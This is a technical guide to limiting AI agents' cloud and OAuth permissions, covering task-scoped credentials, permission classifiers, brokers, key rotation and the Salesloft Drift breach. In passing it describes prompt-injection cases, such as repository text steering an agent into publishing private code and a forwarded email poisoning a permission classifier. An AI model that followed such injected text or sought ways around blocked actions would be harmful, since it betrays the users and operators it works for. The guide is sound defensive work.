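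An agent needs both kinds of test, run repeatedly. If the ledger writer makes a certain call in one run out of 20, ten test runs have a 60% chance of never triggering it. Replaying ordinary work also shows little about what an attacker could do. *Ajar* (2026) tests defenses for agents with calls that a normal run never makes, because the most important excess privileges don't appear in any log.

One cautious way to remove permissions is to keep the old policy and add a statement that denies the unused actions. If something breaks, deleting that statement restores access. D'Antoni and colleagues automated this for six roles and cut the allowed actions by 57% on average. Their first version denied every action because it looked for one pattern that matched all the unused actions, and when those came from different services, the only such pattern was the wildcard `*`.

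### Alerts on misuse of a role

A role's credentials can be stolen even if its permissions are narrow. CloudTrail records the thief's calls under the agent's own role, so the name in the log doesn't reveal the theft. Elastic's rule *AWS Bedrock AgentCore Execution Role Used Outside Its Runtime* (2026) alerts when an AgentCore execution role successfully calls a service it hasn't called in the past seven days. The rule excludes services that most agents use, such as those for logging and model calls. An investigator can then check whether the call came from an outside network.

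The invoice company would have to adapt the rule in several ways:

- **Role names.** The rule only covers roles whose names begin with `AgentCore-` or contain `BedrockAgentCore`, so a role called `document-reader` would never trigger it.
- **Refused calls.** The rule ignores them. The narrower the role, the more of a thief's attempts IAM refuses, and none of those would raise an alert.
- **Familiar services.** A thief who used the reader's credentials to download invoices would be calling a service the reader uses every day. If the company doesn't log data events, those downloads wouldn't appear in CloudTrail at all.
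- **False alarms.** If an agent needs some service one day in 60, about 89% of the days it uses that service would trigger an alert. Elastic suggests excluding such uses after someone has confirmed that they are legitimate.

### Proving what a policy can never allow

A log contains a sample of requests, but some questions concern every possible request. For example, the company may want to know whether the document reader's policy could ever allow it to create a role. Automated reasoning can check this without sending any requests. A program translates the policy into a logical formula that is true for exactly the requests the policy allows. It adds the condition that the action is creating a role, then runs a solver, which either finds a request that satisfies both or proves that none exists.

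AWS built a tool called Zelkova to do this. AWS customers can also use Access Analyzer to check policies against their own security standards. A company could require that no agent's policy allows `iam:PassRole` or access to its payroll bucket, and check every generated policy before using it. The check would catch either permission if it had entered the policy through a hijacked agent's log. D'Antoni and colleagues used the same kind of check to confirm that their narrowed policies never allowed more than the originals.

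The proof only covers the policies given to the solver, so a check of the reader's role alone would miss access granted by the payroll bucket's own policy. Related tools are designed to summarize everything a set of policies allows, but according to *AccessRefinery*, existing ones can time out on complex policies and produce too many results to understand easily.

Automated reasoning also can't determine what an agent needs. Wu, Jenkins and colleagues (2026) point out in *Automatically Tightening Access Control Policies with Restricter* that a tool could remove any combination of the unused permissions and still allow every recorded request. Their program, Restricter, looks for a general rule that fits the log. In their example, a conference lets reviewers read every submitted paper, but the log shows each reviewer reading only papers in their own field, so Restricter limits them to that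 field. The new rule would block reviewers from reading the papers they need when they fill in for a colleague in another field, if nobody had done so while the log was running.

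## Narrowing permissions to one task and passing them between agents

Even a role with no unused permissions covers everything an agent does over a year. While the document reader works on invoice 1047, its role also gives it access to every other file in the `incoming` folder. Removing unused permissions wouldn't narrow this access, because the reader uses this permission every day.

Companies give people broad roles because changing someone's permissions for every task would take too long. Noyan (2026) points out in *Empirical Evaluation of Task-Based Permission Scoping Architecture for AI Agents* that an agent's task arrives as text, so a program can read it and choose the permissions when the work starts.

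Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues (2026) advise developers to tie an agent's permissions to the task at hand rather than to a persistent identity, and to require explicit authorization for any access beyond that task. This non-binding guidance appears in a companion report to the Singapore Consensus, a statement of AI safety research priorities with more than 100 contributors from 13 countries.

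The mismatch is larger for general-purpose agents. *Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning* describes a coding assistant that connects to GitHub with an older type of access token. The token gives it about 40 tools, 16 of which can make changes, in every repository its user can open. To summarize the open issues in one repository, the assistant needs only two read-only tools. A token limited to reading that repository would have stopped a reported attack in which text in a public repository steered an agent into publishing its user's private code. But the assistant will need write access if the user's next task is to fix a failing build.

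### Credentials for invoice 1047

The invoice company can narrow the reader's access with a small program that issues credentials for each task. This issuer is ordinary code with no language model in it, and it runs under its own role, outside all four agents. For one invoice, it works like this:

1. A supplier's file arrives, and the company's intake program saves it as `incoming/1047.pdf`. The storage service notifies the issuer.
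2. The issuer looks up the type of task in a fixed table. For reading an invoice, the table lists one permission, fetching one file.
3. The issuer assumes a role called `invoice-reader-task`, which can fetch any file in the folder, and attaches a session policy that allows only `1047.pdf`.
4. AWS returns temporary credentials that can do only what both policies allow. The issuer delivers them directly to the document reader, so the orchestrator never sees them.
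5. The reader fetches the invoice. If it asks for `1046.pdf`, AWS refuses.
6. The credentials expire 15 minutes after AWS issued them.

The third step takes a few lines of code:

```python
policy = {
    "Version": "2012-10-17",
    "Statement": [{
        "Effect": "Allow",
        "Action": "s3:GetObject",
        "Resource": "arn:aws:s3:::example-invoices/incoming/1047.pdf"
    }]
}

response = sts.assume_role(
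    RoleArn="arn:aws:iam::444455556666:role/invoice-reader-task",
    RoleSessionName="invoice-1047",
    Policy=json.dumps(policy),
    DurationSeconds=900
)
```

According to AWS's *AssumeRole* documentation, temporary credentials last an hour by default, and a program can request as little as 900 seconds. If the agent reading an invoice finishes in 40 seconds, a stolen copy of its 900-second credentials still works for about 14 more minutes, but only on that invoice. The session name identifies the invoice and appears in CloudTrail, so an investigator can see which invoice each call belonged to.

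AWS also limits a program that already runs on temporary credentials to one hour when it assumes another role. This limit applies to the issuer if it runs as a Lambda function. A longer task needs new credentials partway through.

The reader must get S3 access only through the issuer. Its execution role still allows `s3:GetObject`, so the company has to remove that permission and leave only model calls, logs and metrics. The trust policy of `invoice-reader-task` should name only the issuer's role. If it trusted the whole account, any principal there with permission to assume the role could do so without a session policy.

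In AWS's published example, the agent's own code requests the narrower credentials, so a hijacked agent could leave out the session policy. The sample requests an hour of access and attaches the ready-made ReadOnlyAccess policy, which prevents changes but still lets the agent read every file the role can read. Using a separate program to issue credentials adds something to maintain, but a hijacked agent can't change what that program issues, because the program takes its instructions from the storage service.

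The intake program should number the files itself. If it kept suppliers' own file names, a supplier could send a file called `*.pdf` and the issuer would write a session policy for the whole folder, because IAM treats a star in a resource name as a wildcard.

The 2,048-character limit on session policies leaves room for about 39 invoices with names like these. AWS applies a separate limit to the compressed size of the policy and any tags, so a request can fail even if its policy is shorter than 2,048 characters.

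Session tags are another way to set the limit. The issuer attaches the tag `invoice=1047` to the credentials, and the role's own policy allows fetching `incoming/${aws:PrincipalTag/invoice}.pdf`, where AWS fills in the tag's value for each request. Session tags fail more safely than session policies. If a bug makes the issuer leave out the tag, no file matches and the task stops with an error, whereas leaving out a session policy gives the reader access to the whole folder without causing an error.

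The gain differs among the four agents:

| Agent | What its role allows | What it needs for invoice 1047 |
|---|---|---|
| Document reader | Fetch any file in `incoming/` | Fetch `1047.pdf` |
| Ledger writer | Add any row to the ledger | Add a row with the key 1047 |
| Mail sender | Fetch the mail service's API key | The same |
| Orchestrator | Start the other three agents | The same |

IAM can enforce the ledger writer's limit if the ledger is in DynamoDB, an AWS database whose access policies can refer to row keys, but it can't check whether the amount in the row is right. Task credentials do almost nothing to restrict the mail sender, because the API key it fetches works for every supplier.

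### Separate credentials for each tool

Credentials can also differ from tool to tool. AWS notes that agent-building frameworks such as Strands let a developer set them for each connection to a tool server. Suppose the finance assistant has one tool that searches invoices and another that corrects the ledger. If someone tampers with a software library that the search tool depends on, the tool could copy out invoices but couldn't change the ledger.

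These credentials limit the kinds of action a tool can take, but the search tool could still read every invoice. An issuer can limit both the actions and the data by choosing a role for the tool and a session policy for the task.

Ready-made coding assistants are harder to restrict because a developer can choose their role in a settings file but can't make them attach a session policy to each call. If the company runs its own tool servers, it can change their code to attach one. Otherwise, it has to rely on a narrow role prepared in advance.

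### Handing work to another agent

When the orchestrator gives part of a task to the reader, and the reader gives part of that to a helper, each hand-over should only remove permissions:

> permissions for the task ⊇ what the orchestrator can pass on ⊇ what the reader gets ⊇ what the helper gets

The symbol ⊇ means that the set on the left contains everything in the set on the right.

The invoice system's orchestrator can't read invoices, so it can't pass that permission to another agent. The chain of permissions has to start with the task instead of the orchestrator's role. When invoice 1047 arrives, the issuer records that the task allows reading one file, adding one row to the ledger and sending one email. The orchestrator can ask the issuer to give each of these permissions to the agent that does that job, but it can't use them itself or ask for others. An attacker who hijacked the orchestrator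 could interfere with invoice 1047 but not with invoice 1046.

AWS doesn't enforce this rule when one role assumes another. AWS's *Permissions for AssumeRole, AssumeRoleWithSAML, and AssumeRoleWithWebIdentity* explains that the new credentials get the new role's permissions, and that AWS no longer considers the policies on the credentials that made the request. If the issuer gave the orchestrator a session for invoice 1047 that could also assume the ledger writer's role, the orchestrator could get that role's full permissions, for every row in the ledger. The reader can't do this, because its session policy doesn't allow it to assume any role.

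Session tags can carry the limit from one agent to the next. If the issuer marks `invoice=1047` as transitive, AWS copies the tag to every later session in the chain and rejects any request that tries to set it again. When every role's policy refers to the tag, an agent further down the chain may get a different kind of access, but only for invoice 1047.

### Exchanging a token instead of sharing it

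Many services outside AWS use OAuth, the standard behind "Log in with Google" buttons. Suppose an employee asks the orchestrator to find an old invoice in an outside archive, and the orchestrator needs the document reader to do the search. The employee's OAuth token lets its holder read invoices, approve payments and change suppliers' details.

The easiest way to give the reader access to the archive is for the orchestrator to send it a copy of the orchestrator's own token. The reader, which handles text from strangers, could then approve payments. Its requests to the archive would look the same as the orchestrator's, and nobody could cancel its access without cancelling the orchestrator's too. If the token lasted eight hours, the reader could keep using it long after the search ended.

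Jones, Nadalin and colleagues, in *OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange*, define a way to trade one token for another. The orchestrator sends a request to the authorization server, which issues the tokens. The main fields would be:

| Field | Value in this example | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| `subject_token` | The employee's token | Shows on whose behalf the agent will act |
| `actor_token` | A token that identifies the reader | Shows who will act |
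| `audience` | The invoice archive | Limits where the new token works |
| `scope` | Read invoices | Limits what the new token can do |

The server checks both tokens and its own policy, then returns a new token. In the standard's example, the new token is valid for one minute.

The standard distinguishes delegation from impersonation. With delegation, the new token can name both the employee and the reader, and it can record a longer chain if the reader passes the work on. With impersonation, the token names only the employee, and the archive treats the request as the employee's. Delegation is better for agents because the archive can apply different rules to them and its logs show which one acted. Bengio and colleagues report that recent research has converged on delegation.

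Token exchange can narrow permissions, but the authorization server's policy determines whether the new token is actually narrower. The exchange also leaves the original token valid, so an attacker who hijacks the orchestrator can still approve payments with it. If the employee's token is revoked, the reader's token may keep working, because the standard doesn't link the two.

Requesting several permissions at several services in one token can also give the agent more access than it needs. If the orchestrator asked for one token to read the archive and write to the ledger, it would be requesting read and write access to both. Using a separate token for each service avoids this.

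Support for delegation is uneven. *OAuth Actor Profile for Delegation* (McGuinness, 2026), a draft standard from April, argues that the existing specifications have the right parts but no consistent way to represent an agent acting for someone across token formats. A company that uses several identity products should check that the token still names the agent after each exchange.

Narrowing permissions also doesn't control the text that agents send each other. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* recommends separately tracking who gave authority to whom and where the content behind each action came from. If the reader's summary misleads the ledger writer, a permissions check alone would still approve the entry.

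### Choosing permissions from a written request

The issuer's fixed table works because invoices arrive the same way every time. An employee's request to the finance assistant could be about almost anything, so a program has to read it and work out which permissions it requires.

Noyan tested this with 600 written tasks from six departments of an invented company. Each task's label lists the permissions it needs from a set of 15, such as reading a database or sending email outside the company. An independent expert who relabelled tasks agreed almost completely with the original labels. Noyan used 500 tasks for training and 100 for testing.

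The system grants a permission only if it passes three checks: a role ceiling, a classifier and a set of prohibitions. The role ceiling is a fixed list of permissions for each department. The classifier reads the task and predicts which permissions it needs. The prohibitions, which Noyan drew from the company's policy, stop an agent from holding risky pairs of permissions, such as reading a database and sending email outside the company. In the main test, the prohibitions had no measurable effect beyond that of the other two checks, so the results below leave them out. Noyan built the main classifier from RoBERTa-large, a language model with 355 million parameters, which is tiny by current standards. Training it took about 14 minutes on one graphics chip.

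To measure exposure, Noyan gave each permission 1, 2 or 3 points according to its risk. All 15 together add up to 31 points. The results show how many of those points each method took away, on average over the test tasks:

| Permissions the agent gets | Risk-weighted exposure removed |
|---|---|
| All 15 | None |
| Those in the department's role ceiling | 27.9% |
| Those the classifier chose | 84.2% |
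| Those in both | 84.4% |

Both methods look good against a baseline that gives every agent 15 permissions. A company that already has a role for each department would start from the second row, and adding the classifier removes 78.3% of the exposure remaining there.

The measure also counts the removal of permissions that a task needed, so a classifier that refused everything would score 100%. Adding the role ceiling to the classifier raised the score from 84.2% to 84.4%, but only because, in two tasks, the ceiling blocked a permission that the classifier had correctly granted.

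Even so, the classifier was fairly precise. On its own, it granted an average of 4.89 points per task, and about 11% of those (0.53) were unnecessary.

It often granted too little, however. Noyan compared it with Claude Haiku 4.5, a small commercial model from 2025 that received six examples and no extra training:

| At the standard setting | Trained classifier | Claude Haiku 4.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks denied a permission they needed | 21% | 11% |
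| Tasks given a permission they didn't need | 23% | 42% |
| Unnecessary risk points per task | 0.63 | 1.12 |

Because there were only 100 test tasks, the true rate of wrongly denied tasks could plausibly range from 14% to 30% for the trained classifier and from 6% to 19% for Haiku.

Before the experiment, Noyan set two conditions for real use. A classifier had to deny a needed permission in fewer than 10% of tasks, and its precision (the share of its grants that were necessary), averaged across permissions, had to be at least 0.90. Neither model met both conditions at any of six settings. At its strictest setting, the trained classifier reached a precision of 0.941 but denied needed permissions in 27% of tasks. At its most permissive setting, Haiku denied them in 10% of tasks, just missing the target, and its precision fell to 0.697.

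At a rate of 21%, an assistant that handles 1,000 requests a day would fail or stop to ask for permission 210 times. Noyan argues that a wrongly denied permission gives an attacker nothing to use, but people who see that many prompts may stop reading them. According to *Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning*, one vendor found that users of its coding agent approved 93% of permission prompts.

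Part of the problem is that the 15 permissions are so broad. Permission to read databases accounted for a quarter of the unnecessary grants and about a third of the unnecessary risk. That permission covers both harmless and confidential tables, so the classifier can't grant access to one without the other. Noyan suggests splitting it by how sensitive the data is. Cloud permissions are already much finer, but having to choose the right file or table as well would make a classifier's task harder than it was in this test.

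The classifier was also trained and tested on the same six departments, so a company that opened a new department would have to check whether the classifier worked there.

### When the task description is poisoned

The classifier reads text, so an attacker may be able to mislead it. Suppose a supplier's email mentions a need to export all supplier records, and an employee forwards it to the finance assistant with the words "please deal with this". The classifier might grant access to those records before the assistant has done anything. Noyan accepts that the classifier will "faithfully over-grant on a poisoned description". All 600 tasks were legitimate, so the experiment doesn't show how easily this would happen.

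Noyan replies that the role ceiling still holds, because it's a fixed list that no text in the task can change. A misled classifier could give a legal department's agent everything on that department's list, but nothing beyond it. The prohibitions also hold, but without the classifier they reduced only three of the six departments' ceilings, by 11.5% to 13.6%, and they blocked some legitimate tasks.

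That protection is limited. In the test, an agent with the full role ceiling had 22.35 risk points on average, compared with 4.85 when the classifier also had to agree. An attacker who fooled the classifier completely could therefore increase the agent's exposure more than fourfold. The ceilings also ranged from 16 of the 31 points for the legal department to 26 for engineering and security, so an attacker could wait for a task from a department with a high ceiling.

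The document reader's role covers the whole folder, so fooling the issuer would bring back the exposure that task credentials were meant to remove. The company would be no worse off than with the role alone, unless it had widened the role in the meantime. That could easily happen, because a broad role saves developers trouble and seems harmless once a classifier narrows every task.

If a classifier chooses permissions before the agent starts work, a hostile document that the agent reads later can't change them. This protection disappears if the orchestrator writes a new description for each sub-agent and a classifier uses it to choose that sub-agent's permissions, because the description may contain text from the document.

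The safest approach is to give the component that chooses permissions as little outside text as possible. The invoice issuer receives only a file name and a task type. For the finance assistant, the classifier could receive the employee's own words without the forwarded message. But an instruction like "please deal with this" gives little information about the task, so the assistant would have to start with very little access and request more.

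### Permissions that cost the agent something

Two proposals from 2026 leave some permission decisions until the agent is working. *Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning* lets an agent borrow permissions at a price, and *Sovereign Execution Broker* (He and Yu, 2026) approves each change separately.

| | Task credentials | Elastic least privilege | Sovereign Execution Broker |
|---|---|---|---|
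| When a program decides | When the task arrives | When the agent asks for more | Before each change |
| What the agent holds | Credentials for the task | A small baseline and temporary loans | No credentials that can change live systems |
| Evidence | Noyan's test on 100 tasks | An illustrative simulation | A prototype with measurements |

Under elastic least privilege, an agent always has a small set of baseline permissions. It can borrow others for a limited time, within a range that its owner sets, by drawing on a budget that refills gradually. While planning, the agent sees how much of its budget each permission would use, so it can choose a method that uses less or return a permission early. A trusted issuer outside the agent calculates these amounts and enforces the limits.

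The price per minute depends on how powerful the permissions are, how often the agent has asked, and how close it is to a forbidden combination:

> price per minute = 1 / (1 − φ) × sum of (power × repetition factor)

In the paper's example, reading has a power of 1, writing 3 and administering 9. The repetition factor starts at 1 and rises with frequent requests. The forbidden combination is untrusted input, sensitive data, and a way to send data out or change something, all in one session. φ is the fraction of these three elements that the session already has. The multiplier is 1.5 if the session has one and 3 if it has two. The issuer refuses any request that would add the third, regardless of the budget.

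For example, a coding agent has to fix a failing build. Read access uses 1.5 units a minute, and read and write access together use 12. The agent starts with read access, borrows write access only after it finds the fault, and returns both when it finishes. It has read access alone for 14 minutes and both for six, which uses 93 units. Borrowing both for the full 20 minutes would have used 240.

In a second example, injected text controls an agent, which borrows access to one private repository after another. The budget needed for access rises from 3.5 to 49.3 units a minute, and after eight repositories the agent doesn't have enough left for a ninth. The budget only limits how much private code the agent can read. When the agent tries to publish what it has read, the issuer refuses because that combination of permissions is forbidden.

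The issuer enforces these limits even if the agent ignores the prices. The budget puts a ceiling on borrowed power over any period:

> power × time ≤ budget at the start + refill + extra that the owner approves

In the example, an agent that starts with the full budget of 600 units and regains 5 a minute could hold at most 900 unit-minutes of permissions in an hour, equal to 15 read permissions for the whole hour. But it can copy a confidential file in seconds, so limiting how long it holds permissions doesn't limit the harm it can do.

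Nobody has yet shown that agents respond to such prices. The paper's figures come from a short simulation with invented settings, and the paper proposes experiments to test whether agents do respond. An agent might ignore the prices, or save its budget by leaving the task unfinished. Injected text could also make the agent waste its budget and block legitimate work, and high prices could show an attacker where the sensitive data is.

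Sub-agents share their parent's budget and history, so splitting a task among them doesn't evade the limits. Every invoice is untrusted input, so if the company classed its ledger as sensitive and an agent read from it, the rule against dangerous combinations would stop the mail sender from emailing the supplier. The company would then need an exception for each email, or a trusted program that passes only the supplier's address and a fixed message to a separate session.

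### Credentials for a single approved action

He and Yu go further by giving the agent no credentials that can change live systems. The agent proposes one exact action, and a separate component checks the proposal and signs a certificate for it. A broker then verifies the certificate, obtains short-lived credentials and makes the change.

For invoice 1047, the ledger writer might propose adding a row with a particular supplier, amount and account number. If it later asked the broker to record a different amount, the request wouldn't match the certificate and the broker would reject it. The session policy for this invoice couldn't block the changed amount, because IAM can check the row's key but not the amount.

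The broker also checks that the certificate hasn't expired, that nobody has revoked or already used it, and that the system hasn't changed since the approval. For example, it could refuse the entry if someone had edited the supplier's record since then. With the strictest version of this check, the prototype rejected 4.2% of requests in a simulated workload, though some of the changes could be as minor as an edited description.

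The prototype requests AWS credentials that last 900 seconds, the minimum AWS allows. He and Yu report 60-second tokens on Kubernetes, although Kubernetes normally rejects requests for tokens that last less than ten minutes. The lifetime matters less than for task credentials, because on AWS the broker's proxy uses the credentials and the agent never receives them.

He and Yu measured these costs and limits:

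| | Kubernetes | AWS |
|---|---|---|
| Typical delay the broker adds | 28 ms | 137 ms |
| Typical total time for a change | 41 ms | 222 ms |
| Most requests per second | 820 | 240 |

On AWS, most of the delay came from checking the current state of the system, and AWS's limit on how fast it issues credentials capped the number of requests. The delay hardly matters for an agent that takes seconds to read an invoice.

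They also tested nine kinds of invalid request or fault, such as reused certificates and altered parameters, with 1,000 cases each. The broker blocked every unauthorized change. Certificate revocations took up to 5.2 seconds to take effect because the broker checks for them every five seconds. The tests cover faults that He and Yu anticipated, in a system they built themselves. The results also depend on the broker being the only route to the live systems. One forgotten access key in an agent's container would let the agent bypass every check. If the broker fails, all the agents' changes stop.

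The broker can't check whether an approved action is sound. If the certifying component approves an entry with a forged account number, the broker will record it. To catch the forgery, the certifying component has to compare the number with a record that didn't come from the invoice, such as the account number the company has on file.

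## How credential rotation works and what it protects against

AWS renews role credentials automatically, so the mail sender's API key is the only credential in the invoice system that the company has to rotate itself.

### Replacing the mail key

Suppose two programs use the key. The mail sender fetches it from Secrets Manager for every invoice, and an ordinary program uses it on the first of each month to email payment statements to suppliers. The mail service allows two keys at once. A safe rotation then goes like this:

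1. A small rotation program creates a second key at the mail service, with the same permissions as the first. Both keys now work.
2. The program stores the new key in Secrets Manager as a pending version. The mail sender still gets the old key when it asks.
3. The program tests the new key by sending a message to one of the company's own addresses.
4. It makes the new key the current version. The mail sender gets it the next time it fetches the secret. An administrator updates or restarts anything that keeps the old key in memory or in a settings file.
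5. The administrator checks the mail service's records to confirm that nothing still uses the old key, then disables it.
6. For a while, someone watches for failed messages. If anything breaks, they turn the old key back on.
7. The administrator deletes the old key.

Google Cloud and AWS recommend much the same order for their own keys. AWS's *How an IAM administrator can manage IAM user access keys* recommends disabling a key before deleting it because an administrator can reactivate a disabled key but can't recover a deleted one.

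The old and new keys both have to work for a while because the programs don't all switch at the same moment. If the old key stopped working as soon as the new one existed, a mail sender that had fetched the old key a second earlier would fail in the middle of its task. The overlap also lets the company switch back to the old key if the new one lacks a permission.

Step 6 is easy to cut short. If the company rotates the key on 10 June and forgets to update the statement program, nothing will fail until 1 July. By then someone may have deleted the old key. The company should either wait until every program has run once or run the monthly statement program early as a test.

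Secrets Manager can automate much of this with a Lambda function. According to AWS's *Lambda rotation functions*, the function creates a new secret, sets it in the database or service, tests it, and marks it as current. Setting a new database password replaces the old one. But if a service allows two keys, none of these steps disables the old key, so the company has to add a step that does. Otherwise the rotation will finish successfully while a stolen copy of the old key keeps working.

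The function is also a possible confused deputy, because it can change credentials that its callers may not be allowed to change. Someone who could edit a stored secret might replace the server name in it and make the function change a password on a different server. AWS advises first checking that the current credential works and that the old and new versions refer to the same account and server. The procedure doesn't require a language model, so there is no reason to give this job to an agent.

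### Services that allow only one key

If the mail service allows only one key, creating a new one disables the old one immediately. Messages then fail until the new key is in Secrets Manager and the mail sender has fetched it. If the rotation program crashes before it stores the new key, the company may have no working key, because many services display a key only once.

AWS's *Lambda function rotation strategies* describes a similar gap for databases, where the password changes shortly before the stored secret does. AWS considers the risk of refused calls low and recommends retrying. The invoice company can also retry, since a supplier's confirmation can wait a minute. The retry belongs in the mail tool's code, because an agent that gets an error might look for another way to send the message.

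The alternative is to have two accounts at the service, which AWS supports for databases. Each rotation changes the password of the account not in use, then switches the programs to that account. The programs always have a working credential, but any change in permissions has to be made on both accounts, and the previous password stays valid until the next rotation.

### How long a stolen key keeps working

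Suppose the company replaces the mail key every *T* days, and someone copies it at a random moment while it is the current key. On average, half of the interval is left:

> average time a stolen key works = T/2 + overlap

With a 90-day schedule and a one-day overlap, a credential stolen at a random time before its replacement is issued stays valid for an average of 46 more days. With two alternating accounts, the overlap lasts the whole 90 days, and the average rises to 135 days.

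It also matters whether the thief can act before the key stops working. If the thief needs time *d* and there is no overlap, rotation comes first only when the theft happens within the last *d* of the key's life:

> probability that rotation comes first = d/T, when d is less than T

| Time the thief needs | Replaced every hour | Every day | Every 30 days | Every 90 days |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 minutes | 17% (one in six) | 0.7% | 0.02% | 0.008% |
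| 1 hour | Certain | 4% | 0.14% | 0.05% |
| 1 day | Certain | Certain | 3% | 1.1% |
| 14 days | Certain | Certain | 47% | 16% |

An overlap makes these figures worse because it gives the thief that much more time. With a one-day overlap, a thief who needs an hour always succeeds.

A 90-day schedule offers almost no protection against a thief who uses the key within an hour. Google Cloud, which recommends replacing keys at least every 90 days, argues that attackers may take days or weeks to discover a leaked key. But even if they take two weeks, a key leaked at a random point in the 90-day cycle will still work about five times in six. The schedule protects much better against old copies. If someone finds the mail key in a two-year-old backup, the key will be useless.

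The formula assumes that the thief copies the key once and then loses access to the place where it was stored. An attacker who still controls the mail sender can fetch each new key as soon as it becomes current. A thief may also use a stolen key to set up access that survives the rotation, for example by creating another key if the mail service permits it. The company should therefore give the mail key permission only to send messages.

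### Suspected leaks and revocation

When the company rotates a key on a fixed schedule, the old key is probably still secret, so both keys can keep working for several days. If the company suspects a leak, an overlap gives a thief more time to use the old key. Someone with the mail key could write to suppliers in the company's name, which is worse than a few failed confirmations. The company should therefore create and store a new key, disable the old one immediately, and deal with any failures afterwards.

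Revocation means ending a credential's access before it expires, whether or not there is a replacement. If the attacker may still control the mail sender, the company should revoke the key but wait to issue a new one until it has shut the attacker out.

Which credentials to replace depends partly on how serious the compromise is, as MITRE's *Credential Rotation* notes. If the attacker could read everything in the mail sender's container, the company has to replace every secret that was there, not only the one it saw the attacker use.

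### Cutting off temporary credentials

Temporary credentials expire by themselves, but an attacker can do a lot of harm in an hour. AWS's *Permissions for temporary security credentials* states that AWS can't revoke them once it has issued them. IAM checks their permissions at every request, though, so an administrator can take those permissions away. A policy like this, attached to the role, does it:

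```json
{
  "Version": "2012-10-17",
  "Statement": [{
    "Effect": "Deny",
    "Action": "*",
    "Resource": "*",
    "Condition": {
      "DateLessThan": { "aws:TokenIssueTime": "2026-12-01T09:30:00Z" }
    }
  }]
}
```

A policy with a 9:30 cutoff blocks all credentials that a role issued before then, while newer ones work normally. According to AWS's *Revoke IAM role temporary security credentials*, a button in the console adds such a policy. The button sets the cutoff about 30 seconds in the future to cover credentials issued while the policy is still spreading through AWS's systems.

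The policy affects everyone using the role. If the document reader were working on 30 invoices in separate sessions, all 30 would lose access partway through. Each session would then need new credentials, and a program that caches credentials may keep trying the blocked ones until they expire. The interruption can also leave work half done. If the ledger writer had added a row but not yet reported it, the restarted task would have to check for that row to avoid entering the invoice twice.

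A hijacked agent that is still running when its credentials are blocked can fetch new ones. So the company has to stop the agent's microVM first and then block the credentials that may have been copied out of it.

An administrator can also block a single session. AWS's *Disabling permissions for temporary security credentials* shows how to deny access by session name, which is another reason to name each session after its invoice. The company could block `invoice-1047` and let the other sessions finish. Policy changes can take a few minutes to apply, so blocking a session helps little when its credentials last only 15 minutes.

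Both methods use an explicit deny, so they also block access that a bucket's own policy grants. The condition on issue time has no effect on permanent access keys, which an administrator has to deactivate separately.

### The dispute over fixed schedules

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) recommends limited lifetimes for cryptographic keys, but it forbids routine changes of people's passwords.

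NIST's *Recommendation for Key Management* (2025), a draft revision of its existing guidance, suggests replacing most authentication keys within one or two years. Limiting a key's lifetime reduces the damage if the key is compromised and gives attackers less time to get past its protections. NIST explains the choice between one year and two mainly by the greater chance of unauthorized access over the longer period. It calls the suggested lifetimes "only rough order-of-magnitude guidelines".

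PCI DSS, the payment card industry's security standard, requires the companies it covers to change the passwords of application and system accounts periodically and after a suspected compromise. Each company sets the frequency through its own risk analysis, according to the rule's text as reproduced by WithPCI. The rule has been mandatory since the end of March 2025, according to myctrl.tools. Cloud providers, including AWS, recommend changing access keys every 90 days, a much shorter interval than the lifetimes NIST suggests.

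NIST's *Digital Identity Guidelines* (2025) forbid services from requiring periodic password changes but require them to force a change when there is evidence of a compromise. The 2017 edition had only advised against periodic changes. NIST explained at the time that people choose weaker passwords when they expect to change them soon. When they do change them, they often alter the old password only slightly, such as by raising a number by one, so a thief who has the old password can guess the new one.

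This reasoning doesn't apply to the mail key. The mail service generates it at random, no one has to remember it, and the new key doesn't resemble the old one.

The objection about human handling does carry over. If an administrator copies each new key into a chat message, every rotation creates another chance of a leak. NIST's key guidance likewise says that when people distribute keys by hand, changing them more often may increase the risk of exposure. It also warns that short key lifetimes can be counterproductive where outages are a serious concern and replacing keys is prone to error. Google Cloud advises against relying on automatic key expiry for rotation, because one missed replacement causes an outage. These problems grow when many agents share a key.

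Waiting for evidence of a compromise is also riskier for a machine secret than for a password. A person may notice an unfamiliar login, but a copied API key can go unnoticed unless someone studies the mail service's logs. Many people also log in with a second factor, such as a code from their phone, while the mail key works on its own. The PCI Security Standards Council makes a similar distinction for people. Its 90-day rule applies only where a password is the sole factor, and even then a company can continuously analyze the security of its accounts instead.

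HashiCorp's *Secret rotation strategies to protect your applications* overstates the benefit of regular rotation when it claims that it "ensures the secret is not compromised". Rotation can't guarantee that, but it can make a compromised secret useless sooner.

Automatic rotation of the mail key every week or month is worthwhile. It takes little effort once it works, disables forgotten copies of the key, and shows that the procedure works before an emergency. The case for rotating the key by hand every quarter is weaker. Manual rotation keeps the staff in practice, but it exposes the key to more people and gives little protection against a thief who acts quickly.

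### The Salesloft Drift theft

In August 2025, attackers used stolen OAuth tokens to copy data from customers of Drift, an AI chat agent that companies put on their websites. Its maker, Salesloft, held tokens that let Drift work with customers' other systems, including Salesforce, where many companies keep sales and support records. Google told The Hacker News (2025) that the theft may have affected more than 700 organizations.

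Clari/Salesloft's *Trust Center* reports that the attackers got into Salesloft's account on GitHub, a service for storing code, and later into Drift's AWS environment, where they obtained the tokens. They didn't need to trick the chat agent. Some of the tokens were refresh tokens, which a program exchanges for new access tokens without anyone logging in again. Short-lived access tokens do little to stop a thief who also has a valid refresh token.

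These dates come from Salesloft's reports and from Larsen, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Widespread Data Theft Targets Salesforce Instances via Salesloft Drift*, Google's account of the campaign:

| Date in 2025 | Event |
|---|---|
| 22 March | The intrusion begins |
| March to June | The attackers download code from Salesloft's GitHub account |
| 8 to 18 August | They export data from customers' Salesforce systems |
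| 9 August | They read email in a very small number of Google Workspace accounts |
| 20 August | Salesloft and Salesforce revoke all of Drift's active Salesforce tokens |
| 28 August | Google confirms the theft of email tokens, which it also revokes |
| 5 September | Salesloft takes Drift offline |
| 16 September | Drift comes back online |

Salesloft's mass revocation on 20 August cut off the stolen Salesforce tokens for every customer, which was possible because the tokens all belonged to one application. This included customers who didn't yet know about the theft, such as Workday, which learned of the problem three days later. The last known export was two days before the revocation, so it is hard to tell how much further theft it prevented.

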